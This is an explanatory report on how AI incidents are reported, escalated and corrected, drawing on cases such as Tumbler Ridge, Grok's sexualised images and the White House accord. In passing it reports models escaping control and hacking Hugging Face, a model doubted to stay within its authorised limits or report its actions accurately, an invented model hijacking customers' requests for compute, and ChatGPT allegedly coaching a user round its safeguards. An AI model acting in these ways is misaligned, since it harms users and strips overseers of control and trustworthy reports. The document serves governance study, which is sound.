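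Ziosi and colleagues list better reporting of serious incidents among the things California still has to secure. *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) reports that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan promised a "comprehensive" package of bills at a hearing on 27 October. Lawmakers introduced the first of them on 7 December. *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* (White) reports that these include additional reporting requirements for SB 53.

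### Ten incidents, four faults

Gomez and colleagues had already found much the same weaknesses in a stress test that considered the law as it stood in April 2026. They wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, and applied them in order:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Does an existing exclusion apply, such as one for military systems?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control of it? If so, escalate at once, whether or not anyone has come to harm.
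4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, assess them together.
5. Is the harm of a recognised kind, and does it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-point scale?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a fault that could affect other systems or countries?

Each case ends in one of three results. "Escalate" means countries should coordinate a response, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is needed. Five of the ten cases ended in escalation, two in an alert and three in a discard.

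| Case | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers using Claude | Escalate | Immediate trigger |
| Sexualised images made with Grok | Escalate | Severe when taken together |
| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate | Severe when taken together |
| Russian influence campaigns | Escalate | Pattern, spread and lasting damage |
| Propaganda planted in AI training data | Escalate | Pattern, spread and lasting damage |
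| Exposed database of an AI agent platform | Alert | Near miss |
| Agent that publicly attacked a programmer | Alert | Warning sign without severe harm |
| Alleged ricin plot | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| Military targeting systems | Discard | Military exclusion |
| School shooter whom OpenAI had flagged | Discard | AI did not cause the attack |

The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI. The Hugging Face intrusion would presumably have required immediate escalation under their third step, because OpenAI lost control of its models. The last case in the table is less reassuring, because the developer had a warning in its own records but the criteria exclude the case, since they cover only harm caused by AI.

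The exercise is small and depends on judgement. Gomez and colleagues chose the ten cases, wrote the criteria and decided the results, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. They treated the Grok and chatbot cases as severe, for instance, although neither reached level 4 in any category. With only ten cases, the exercise can show that a rule misses some incidents but not how many.

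The team used the exercise to identify four faults in the EU's and California's rules.

Some reporting triggers miss incidents because they wait for confirmed harm. The clearest example is California's clause on stolen weights, under which the duty to report begins only after somebody is hurt. Gomez and colleagues would drop the harm requirement when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and its results.

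A reporting trigger applied to one event at a time can miss harm that adds up across many. No single Grok image would have met a test of mass harm, although thousands of people were making them. Unlike Europe's banking rules, SB 53 has no rule for adding incidents together. Gomez and colleagues propose grouping incidents that share a technical fault, a dangerous capability or a context of use, with a different time window for each kind of group.

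**Some triggers use wording that nobody can test.** Under the AI Act, a serious incident can be an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". To apply this, an engineer would need a list of all those obligations, an account of what breaches each one, and a way to spot a breach in the company's data. Time does not always solve the problem. Four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, the US still has no settled definition of what to report, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

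Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, suggest agreeing on measurable proxies beforehand. For instance, a company that sells a hiring program could flag a possible breach of discrimination law whenever the program shortlists women at less than 80% of the rate for men. The test would miss some breaches, but staff could apply it without waiting for a lawyer.

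The fourth fault is **treating a continuing harm as a single event**. Better drafting can correct the first three fairly easily, but this one needs a different kind of rule.

### Standing conditions and tolerances

A standing condition is harm that continues at a low rate across many users, with no single event to report. For example, a chatbot might confirm a few users' delusions every day. The harm has no clear beginning or end, so a 15-day reporting deadline has no start date. The harm also crosses borders all the time. If that is enough to trigger a report, the trigger is met continually, and otherwise the harm is never reported.

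Gomez and colleagues propose adapting the thresholds used in finance. Banks always lose some money to fraud, so they compare their losses with a baseline and escalate when the losses exceed a set tolerance. The Bank of England also requires firms to set "impact tolerances", the points at which disruption to an important service becomes intolerable. The AI equivalent would be a limit on the rate of a continuing harm, and exceeding it would be the reportable event.

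Suppose a developer checks a random 100,000 of its chatbot's conversations each week for answers that confirm a delusion. It finds an average of 40 a week over six months and uses that as the baseline. It agrees with a regulator to report if the count exceeds 70 in any week, or averages more than 50 over four weeks. The next four counts are 44, 49, 53 and 58. No count exceeds 70, but their average is 51, so the developer must report. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, because if the true rate were still 40, a four-week average would exceed 50 only about one time in a thousand.

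With 50 million conversations a week, that rise means about 25,500 harmful answers a week instead of 20,000. None of them would count as an incident under SB 53.

The original 20,000 harmful answers a week in this example never trigger a report, because they are the baseline for the tolerance. If use doubles and the rate stays at 40, the number of harmful answers also doubles without breaching the tolerance. A limit like the Bank of England's, based on what is tolerable instead of what is usual, would address both problems if it covered the total as well as the rate.

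The baseline can also drift. If the rate rises by 2% a month, it goes from 40 to about 51 in a year. But if the developer keeps recalculating the baseline from the previous six months, the current rate is never more than about 7% above the baseline, so it never reaches a limit set 25% above it. This worry is realistic because Anthropic's researchers found that conversations with the potential to disempower users became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. A developer should not be able to move its own baseline without explaining why to someone outside the company.

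Regulators are far from being able to use tolerances across the industry. Banks could compare their losses only after they had agreed on what to count, and OpenAI and Anthropic still measure different things. Gomez and colleagues want common categories of harm first, then continuous measurement, then limits. That order is right for comparing companies, but a single developer could set a limit for its own chatbot now. Tolerances may also work less well for AI developers than for banks, because banks can count fraud in money and often bear the loss themselves, whereas a developer can overlook a user's delusion without losing money.

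### The dispute over near misses

Public health provides the best argument for requiring reports before much harm has occurred. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a country must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS or a new influenza that infects people, because by the time the number of cases looked alarming, it would be too late to contain the disease. Aviation goes further by investigating near misses without assigning blame.

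The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include OpenAI and Anthropic, instead has developers share safety information with one another voluntarily. The case for this approach is that a company will tell its peers sooner, and in more detail, than it will tell an authority that can punish it. Attackers could also exploit details of a new weakness, so sharing them with a small circle of experts may be safer than reporting them to a government. A broad duty to report would also bring in many cases like the near miss that Gomez and colleagues tested, in which security researchers got into an exposed database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. Ordinary software companies make such mistakes too, and an office that received a report of every one could easily overlook an escaped model.

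Events in 2026 suggest that relying on developers to disclose incidents voluntarily is not enough. When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had ever disclosed a containment failure. Other developers may have had no such failures, or may not have disclosed them. Sharing information within the industry also does little for a company like Hugging Face, which needs the warning before a model reaches its systems.

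Gailmard and colleagues recommend a compromise in which reports are compulsory for severe events and voluntary for the rest. This would address most of the objections on both sides. The compulsory list could start with the three immediate triggers that Gomez and colleagues propose. Few events would qualify, so the number of reports would be manageable, and companies would not have to decide under pressure whether a harm was severe enough to report.

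Aviation's promise not to assign blame is harder to apply to AI. White reports that California's Attorney General has sued OpenAI, claiming that it failed to secure and monitor the models that hacked Hugging Face. The hack harmed Hugging Face, which is entitled to see someone held responsible. But other developers will have noticed that OpenAI's disclosure preceded a lawsuit. If a model escapes and does no damage, the state could waive penalties for developers who report it promptly, as the FAA does for pilots who report their mistakes to NASA.

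### Looking for reports in 480 incidents

Checking a large set of past incidents to see which ones the law would have caught would make these arguments easier to settle. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) comes closest. It covers 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, excluding scams and other deliberate misuse. It uses automated searches of the news reports and database records to look for signs that anyone had done what the EU's AI Act, the EU's data-protection law and a voluntary US framework call for.

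The study found no sign of a formal report in 82.9% of the incidents to which it considered the AI Act's reporting rule relevant. In 77.1% of all the incidents, it found no sign of the monitoring that the Act requires.

These figures do not show that companies broke the law. The reporting rule for high-risk systems does not bind anyone until December 2027, and many of the incidents happened before the Act existed. Confidential reports to regulators would also not appear in newspapers. The study also did not test whether each incident met the legal definition, so it does not show how many the triggers would miss.

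Companies' own monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents. Of those 24, 87.5% showed at least partial compliance with the monitoring rule, against 5.3% of the rest. Some of that gap comes from the method, because Mumtaz and colleagues used the way an incident came to light as part of their evidence of monitoring. They also warn that the database probably omits many problems that companies find and fix quietly.

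Even allowing for that bias, the count of 24 matters because a duty to report what a company has discovered does not cover harm it has not looked for. Outsiders such as journalists, users and researchers brought the other 456 incidents to light. Companies were often able to act once someone told them. In 57.5% of the incidents there was some sign of a recall, suspension or withdrawal, mostly after the harm had become public.

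## Who must act on a warning

A company can know about a harm and still do nothing because nobody has the job of deciding. Suppose that on a Friday evening the pharmacy's automatic check finds eight unsafe doses per million dosing questions, above its limit of five. An analyst emails a shared inbox. The pharmacist who reads the message on Monday has no power to switch off the chatbot and raises it with the manager who does, but the manager has never heard of the limit. They agree to discuss it at Thursday's product meeting. The check worked and the limit was clear, but by that meeting the chatbot will have gone on giving unsafe doses for six days.

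The pharmacist who had the information lacked the authority to act on it, and the manager who could have acted did not have the information. Neither had a deadline. A workable plan gives one named person the information, the authority and a deadline, and names a deputy to cover overnight.

### What each party can do

Several organisations may receive the same warning, and their powers differ.

| Party | What it usually knows | What it can do | What limits it |
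|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's faults, and chats on its own service | Restrict, change or withdraw a model on its own servers | It loses revenue |
| Deployer | Its customers and how they use the product | Switch off its product and warn customers | It usually cannot repair the model |
| Cloud host | Who is renting computers, and how many | Cut off the computers | It seldom sees the harm |
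| Board | What managers tell it | Overrule or replace managers | It meets only occasionally |
| Outside auditor | What its contract lets it examine | Report that a safeguard has failed | It cannot order a repair |
| Regulator | What companies report and what it finds itself | Investigate, fine or order changes, if the law allows | It often learns late |

Each company can assume that another is dealing with the problem. The pharmacy may wait for the developer to repair the model, while the developer assumes that the pharmacy has switched off dosing answers. Their contract should therefore state who acts first. This should normally be the deployer, because it can stop its own product without affecting anyone else's. A cloud host is better used as a last resort, because cutting off a customer's computers stops harmless uses along with harmful ones.

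### Four stages of a response

The fullest plan for the developer's part comes from O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, who adapted it from the way security teams handle computer break-ins. It has four stages:

1. *Prepare.* The developer works out what could go wrong, sets the triggers for action, and writes down who does what. It also agrees with customers what they will use if the model goes offline.
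2. *Monitor and analyse.* Staff test the released model regularly and watch for the triggers. When an alert comes in, they decide whether it is a real incident, a false alarm or something harmless, such as an approved security test, and pass serious cases upwards.
3. *Execute.* The developer tells the relevant authorities and other companies, judges how severe the incident is, contains it, and then repairs the cause. Banning a user who is designing a pathogen contains that incident. Stopping the model from helping the next person is the repair.
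4. *Recover and follow up.* Someone decides whether the model is safe to restore. The developer notifies its customers and investigates why it missed the danger beforehand.

O'Brien and colleagues want one clear owner for the whole process, and suggest a security operations centre, a team that watches a company's systems around the clock. They wrote their plan for catastrophes, and it covers only models that the developer still controls. The pharmacy could still use the same stages with a much smaller team.

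The first stage includes deciding who may shut a model down. Some decisions have to be automatic, because a filter can't wait for a manager's approval before blocking a weapon design. People still need the power to act when something looks wrong but no automatic trigger has fired. O'Brien and colleagues illustrate both with an invented emergency, in which a model hijacks other customers' requests to gain computing power. Between 1 and 2 a.m., about 15% of its answers are unrelated to the question, rising to 30% over the next hour. An automatic rule cuts off most customers when 3% of answers are marked unsatisfactory. By 5 a.m. the security team has identified a hack. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team's leader follows the written plan and shuts the model down alone.

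In this story, only about a tenth of the bad answers reach a person who could mark them, and the rest go straight into other software. If the 3% limit is measured against all answers, the automatic rule fires only when about 30% are bad. A company that sets such a limit needs to work out how much harm it represents.

Developers can also share the power to stop a system. Toyota gave every worker on its production line an Andon cord, which could halt the line. An invented example shows how much the rule for sharing this power matters. Suppose three managers judge independently, and each would recognise a real danger 70% of the time and wrongly stop a safe system 5% of the time.

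| Who can stop the system | Real dangers stopped | Safe systems stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One manager decides | 70% | 5% |
| Any one of the three | 97% | 14% |
| Two must agree | 78% | 0.7% |
| All three must agree | 34% | 0.01% |

Requiring everyone to approve a pause would let two-thirds of real dangers continue in this case, even though the rule seems careful. If a pause would cause little disruption, any one manager should be able to order it. Restarting the system can require more agreement, because the pause gives people time to investigate.

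### The Tumbler Ridge warning

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then six people at the local secondary school. OpenAI had flagged and banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. According to the Wall Street Journal, she had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the account, and some wanted to tell the Canadian police.

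OpenAI's standard for a referral was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. Its leaders decided that the account did not meet that standard, so the police heard nothing until after the shooting.

OpenAI changed the standard within weeks of the attack. In a letter to the Canadian government, it said that a user could now meet its criteria without ever mentioning the target, means or timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, it would have referred the account it banned in June. It also promised a direct line to the Canadian police, and disclosed that the shooter had opened a second account, which it found only after her name became public.

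The old standard depended on facts that OpenAI's staff could hardly know, such as whether the user had a gun or had chosen a day. The police had already visited the home over concerns about mental health, and had once seized guns there and later returned them. A referral in June might not have prevented the shooting eight months later, but it would have let the police consider the chats alongside what they already knew.

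The ban also took away OpenAI's best way to observe the danger and did nothing to reduce it. A company that considers a user threatening enough to ban should at least have to record why it is not telling anyone else.

*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports allegations that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, blocked recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this. If the allegation is true, people responsible for the company's reputation overruled people responsible for safety. If it is false, OpenAI could rebut it more easily if it had a written rule giving the decision to a named safety officer and a record of that officer's reasons.

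British Columbia has sued OpenAI in California over its failure to warn the police. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that the province also claims OpenAI never delivered the safety reforms it promised when its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised.

Later reporting added a second kind of warning. In September, the journalist Mark Follman published some of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. The chatbot taught her how to get round its safeguards, according to Vennavally-Rao (2026), *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*. Follman (2026), *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter*, quotes one of its replies: "You can still be twisted." CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* reports that an amended lawsuit alleges ChatGPT also helped her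 to 3D-print a high-capacity magazine.

If those accounts are right, the same chats required two decisions: whether the user was dangerous enough to report to the police, and whether the model was encouraging her and might be encouraging other people. Banning one account cannot correct a fault in the model, so a reviewer who reads a threatening chat also needs a way to alert the engineers, with a deadline for their reply.

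### Two hundred referrals

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown, and *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that there is no baseline for comparison. The figure doesn't show whether staff reviewed 300 threatening users or 30,000 to find those cases, or whether the police found a real danger in most of them or almost none.

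*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. To be useful, it should give the number of users whom reviewers considered, the share they referred, the time from first flag to referral, and what the police found. Police forces will not always tell OpenAI the outcome, but even a sample of 50 cases would be more informative than the total.

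The police can act on a good warning, as one referral shows. In March 2026, Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old Goldman Sachs analyst in Florida, began telling ChatGPT about a break-up. He went on to threaten to rape and kill his former girlfriend, writing that he would kill her by the end of the month and describing waiting in a gym car park with a gun. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. In May, federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his messages, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese account of a USA Today story.

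Officers then visited the woman, who had kept screenshots of threatening and harassing messages he had sent her directly. They arrested him that month. In August he pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking, in a deal that gave him eight years' probation and no prison sentence. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reports that he had told ChatGPT he had bought several guns, but that his lawyer said he owned none.

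Nobody can know whether he would have carried out the threats, but the referral was justified because he had named a victim, a method and a date, and his messages to her confirmed that he was already harassing her. The delay is more worrying, because a threat to kill by the end of the month leaves at most 31 days to act, and two months of messages had built up by the time the sheriff's office received them. The file also omitted ChatGPT's replies, so the officers could not tell from it whether the chatbot had calmed him or encouraged him.

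Anthropic's best-known referral began in September 2025, when it detected state-backed hackers using its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations. Over the next ten days it banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Warning the targets directly gave them a chance to protect themselves without waiting for the police. The woman in Florida had at least as strong a claim to a warning as a company with a security department.

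### The therapist's duty to warn

American courts faced a similar problem long before chatbots. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out who she was. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him, found him rational and let him go, and the psychologist's superior ordered no further action to detain him. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her parents, and Poddar killed her two months later.

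In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That could mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. California later narrowed therapists' liability to cases where a patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Other states have different rules, and some permit a warning but do not require one.

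The case shows that passing on a warning does not ensure that anyone acts on it. The psychologist recognised the danger and told the police, but each person who could have reached Tarasoff left it to somebody else to warn her.

Zhou's threats would closely fit California's rule for therapists. OpenAI said it did not report the Tumbler Ridge account because it had not found credible or imminent planning, which suggests that the account would have fitted the rule much less well. A school or a town may also be harder to treat as an "identifiable victim" than one former girlfriend. A rule copied from the one for therapists could therefore miss some of the attacks that kill the most people.

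The comparison has other limits. A therapist has professional training, sees a patient repeatedly and can ask what he means, whereas a developer has hundreds of millions of users and knows most of them only through text. Some of those users are writing novels, so an apparent threat may be fiction. It would be unreasonable to hold OpenAI responsible for recognising every threat in every chat. But once trained reviewers have read a conversation and judged it alarming, their position is much closer to a therapist's, and a legal duty could begin at that point. A company could avoid this duty by reviewing fewer chats, so the law would also have to require a minimum level of review.

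### Missed attacks and wrongful reports

The base-rate problem limits how freely a company should call the police. In the earlier invented example, only about 1 in 1,100 users flagged by the software was planning violence, and about 1 in 13 among those who remained after human review. Suppose the police can stop a third of the real attacks they hear about. The company would then make 36 wrongful reports for each attack prevented if it reported everyone who remained after review, and about 3,300 if it reported everyone the software flagged.

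Many people would accept 36 unnecessary police visits to stop a mass shooting, but few would accept 3,300. A visit can frighten a family and leave a record, and armed officers sometimes injure or kill people in a mental health crisis. The acceptable number also depends on how the police respond. A mistaken report does much less harm if they start by checking their own files and phoning a relative than if they arrive with guns drawn.

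Reports can also deter people from asking for help. *Doing Their Duty* (Griffin Edwards, 2014) compared American states that adopted duty-to-warn laws at different times and estimated that mandatory duties increased homicides by about 5%. This may be because patients hid violent thoughts or therapists avoided dangerous patients. The states did not adopt their laws at random, so something else could explain part of the difference. But the result is a good reason not to assume that a stricter duty always saves lives.

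Someone who is afraid to confide in ChatGPT might talk to a doctor instead, which would often be better, or to nobody. OpenAI has tried to limit this deterrent effect by treating self-harm differently from threats to others. In August 2025 it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply when a user threatens to kill someone else and then himself, as Zhou did.

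OpenAI is also adding steps that stop short of calling the police. ChatGPT will give more guarded answers when recent chats contain warning signs, and may end conversations that fixate on violence. A specific person must still be responsible for each step. For threats to others, a safety officer could have 24 hours to refer the case or write down why not, without approval from the public relations or policy staff. A second officer could check a sample of the decisions not to refer each month.

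### The White House accord

Decisions about a whole model affect far more people than a police referral does, and cost the company far more. The United States has dealt with them through a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

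1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that managers fix the problems.

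On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the first deadlines. Each company is to set up its internal team and hire its outside auditor by 31 December. Reuters reported that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the board reviews also have a January date.

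Having an auditor report to independent directors is sound because the auditor can tell them things that managers would prefer to leave out. American company law has a similar rule for accounts, under which independent directors on the audit committee appoint and oversee the auditor. But public companies also face a regulator that inspects their auditors, and executives can go to prison for knowingly certifying false accounts.

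The accord has nothing comparable and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that a company faces no penalty for missing the dates. The task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, can call meetings and ask for progress, but the accord gives it no power to order a model offline. If an auditor reports in February that a company's controls have failed, the board can ignore the report without breaking any rule the accord created.

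The four layers identify people to look for problems and see that someone fixes them, but they also omit two things a response plan needs: a level of harm at which a company must stop using a model, and a deadline for stopping. The companies could add both to the January standards. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord leaves room for later laws and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". If Congress writes a law, it could give a regulator access to the auditors' findings and penalise companies that leave serious ones uncorrected.

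### When the company decides for itself

For now, developers can stop a model when they choose to. The day before the accord, OpenAI confirmed that it had dropped the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Internal tests had raised doubts about whether the model would stay within its authorised limits and report its own actions accurately, according to Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026). These were good reasons, because a company can't supervise an agent that exceeds its permissions and then gives a false account of what it did.

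OpenAI gave up an expected product to avoid a danger that had not yet hurt any customer, which counts against the view that companies always yield to commercial pressure. But Basu also cites a New York Times report, published the next day, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI gave up the product when its earlier incidents were already public and politicians were watching, so that decision is weak evidence of what it would do about a danger that only its own staff knew about.

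The conflict of interest can lead even an honest manager to believe that an ambiguous test result is probably a false alarm. An executive who delays a release can see the lost sales within a week, but nobody can identify the people the delay saved from injury. If a competitor releases a similar model in the meantime, the delay may look pointless as well as expensive. O'Brien and colleagues list damage to the company's reputation, finances and legal position among the reasons a developer may hesitate, and warn that a careful company can fall behind a less careful one.

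Altman has acknowledged a form of this pressure. He said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Staying private frees the company from daily stock market pressure, but private investors also expect growth, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from them at the same time.

Drug trials offer a better model. During the COVID-19 pandemic, AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Eli Lilly all paused trials after participants fell ill, before anyone knew whether the product had caused the illness. As O'Brien and colleagues describe the process, the investigator reports the illness to the company, which tells the regulator and an independent safety board. Either the company or the board can pause the trial. The board then investigates and recommends whether to restart, and regulators review its advice. AstraZeneca needed approval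 in five countries to resume one of its trials.

This arrangement lets a company stop a system quickly on its own but requires others to agree before it restarts. The process can be slow, and a developer would need an exception for services that hospitals or emergency crews depend on. The arrangement would also need outside experts who could review the evidence within days, because a board that took three months over every fault would discourage managers from reporting faults.

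The pharmacy could set up a small version before its chatbot goes live. The manager with the off switch would report to the chief pharmacist instead of the head of sales, and would not lose a bonus for using it. If the weekly check result exceeded the limit, she would have four hours to switch off dosing answers or record why not. She would need an outside pharmacist's agreement to switch them back on, and the pharmacist's fee would be the same whether or not they agreed.

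## Correcting or withdrawing a system in use

A manager with the power to act can choose corrective actions ranging from blocking one customer's account to withdrawing the whole product. Stronger actions usually stop more of the harm but take more away from people who were getting good answers. The speeds in the table are rough and apply to a system that the company runs itself.

| Action | How fast it can work | What legitimate users lose | How to check that the harm has stopped |
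|---|---|---|---|
| Block an account | Minutes | Nothing, unless the company blocks the wrong person | Look for the same person on a new account |
| Add a filter | Hours or days | Some good answers | Try to get round it, and count the good answers it blocks |
| Limit a feature or a group of users | Minutes to a day, if a switch exists | The feature | Look for the same harm elsewhere in the product |
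| Retrain | Days to months | Sometimes abilities they relied on | Repeat every test, not only the one that failed |
| Roll back to an earlier version | About a day | Improvements made since then | Try the failing cases on the earlier version first |
| Recall | Days to months | Depends on the repair | Confirm that every unit has the repair, then watch for repeats |
| Withdraw | Minutes | Everything | Confirm that no copy or connected product is still running |

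### From blocking a user to withdrawing the product

Blocking an account helps only when the user is the source of the harm. It would stop a customer who uses the pharmacy's chatbot to forge prescriptions, at least until he opens a second account, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did. But blocking one parent's account wouldn't fix a chatbot that confuses pounds with kilograms, because the next parent would get the same wrong answer.

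A filter can stop a known kind of bad answer for every user at once, but it also blocks some good ones. Suppose the chatbot gives eight unsafe doses per million dosing answers. A filter that catches nearly all of them but wrongly blocks 1% of the safe answers would block about 10,000 safe answers per million. A narrower rule can be much less disruptive. If the chatbot had to confirm the unit before giving any dose by weight, customers would only have to answer one more question.

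Limiting a feature is often the quickest way to stop a serious harm whose cause nobody understands yet. The pharmacy could switch off the chatbot's dosing advice for children within minutes and leave the rest running. But parents might then ask the same question in its general health section, so staff have to check whether the chatbot is still giving wrong doses.

Retraining changes the model itself, so it can correct answers that no filter would recognise. It takes longer, and any change to a complex system can create a fault somewhere else. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes an example. In August 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, released an update that changed how its cars predicted other vehicles' movements. After the update, a Waymo car that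 had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing, because the software classed the car as blocking the bus. A repair to the pharmacy's dosing answers could similarly make its advice on allergies worse.

Rolling back to an earlier version is faster. OpenAI took about a day to do it with GPT-4o. But a rollback works only if the earlier version lacks the fault. If the pharmacy's chatbot has confused pounds with kilograms since its launch, there is no good version to return to. A rollback can also bring back faults that the company had fixed, including security holes.

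In a recall, the maker formally declares a safety defect and must fix it in every affected unit. The product may not have to be returned, because the maker can sometimes fix it with a software update. Withdrawal ends the service. A company can do this in minutes for a model on its own servers, but not for a model with open weights. Customers are then likely to go elsewhere, and some may turn to a chatbot that gives worse advice.

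After any of these actions, a week without incidents is weak evidence that the repair worked. By the rule of three, the pharmacy would need 600,000 dosing answers without an unsafe one to be confident that the rate was below its limit of five per million. Testing the chatbot with weights in pounds is much quicker but checks only for the known fault. The pharmacy should therefore keep the feature off until the chatbot passes that test, then continue sampling ordinary answers for new faults.

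It is usually better to restrict the system broadly at first and relax the restriction as evidence shows that the repair works. A company that starts with the mildest action and moves to a stronger one each time one fails lets people get hurt at every step. Starting with a broad restriction takes preparation, which seems to be rare. Mumtaz and colleagues found public signs of an incident response plan in only 7.3% of their 480 incidents.

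### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh analysed its output for 24 hours on 5 and 6 January 2026 and counted an average of about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour. Five other leading sites for such images averaged 79 an hour, according to *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a Bloomberg story published in The Star. Gomez and colleagues mistakenly credit the 6,700 figure to the research group AI Forensics and call it a peak.

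AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined more than 20,000 of Grok's images and found people in minimal attire in 53% of them. Another AI model classified about 2% of the images as showing people who appeared to be 18 or younger.

Estimates of the total are less certain. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) puts it at around 3 million images in about eleven days, or some 270,000 a day. Of the total, 23,000 probably showed minors. Firstpost reports that another firm, Peryton Intelligence, counted nearly 200,000 requests on the busiest day, 2 January. The two counts probably measure different things, since one request can produce several images. Even at the lower figure, nobody could have handled the harm by reviewing one account at a time.

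X's first response focused on users. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* reports that Grok's official account admitted "lapses in safeguards" in early January. Around the same time, Musk warned that people who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. On 9 January X limited image editing to paying users. On 14 January it announced a worldwide block on edits that put real people in revealing clothing, and a block on generating such images wherever they are illegal. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes the same sequence.

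The limit to paying users was a poor first restriction. It reduced the number of people who could make the images and tied each one to a payment, but anyone willing to pay could carry on. X could instead have switched off all editing of photographs of people while it built a filter. People with harmless uses, such as trying out a new haircut, would have lost the feature for a week or two, whereas each day of delay added about 160,000 images at the rate Oh measured.

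The later restrictions worked on X but not on Grok's own website and app. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) repeated the earlier test and found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. On the website and app, people could still make far more explicit pictures, including full nudity and sexual acts. On 19 January the group was still finding images of people it suspected were minors, and it passed them to French regulators. The tests don't show whether xAI later blocked explicit images on the website and app.

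The fall in the share of "minimal attire" images on X is also hard to interpret. The category includes images such as an invented model in a swimwear advertisement, so a system that worked properly would still produce some. The share can also fall because people make more harmless pictures. A better check would count edits of real people's photographs on every version of the product, using the same method before and after each restriction.

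Governments had few precise tools. Several demanded internal data, proposed new rules or threatened to suspend X and Grok. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January. In the United States, Grok kept operating with limited government intervention, according to Bloomberg's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026). A research group, rather than a regulator, published the test showing that the app still had the fault.

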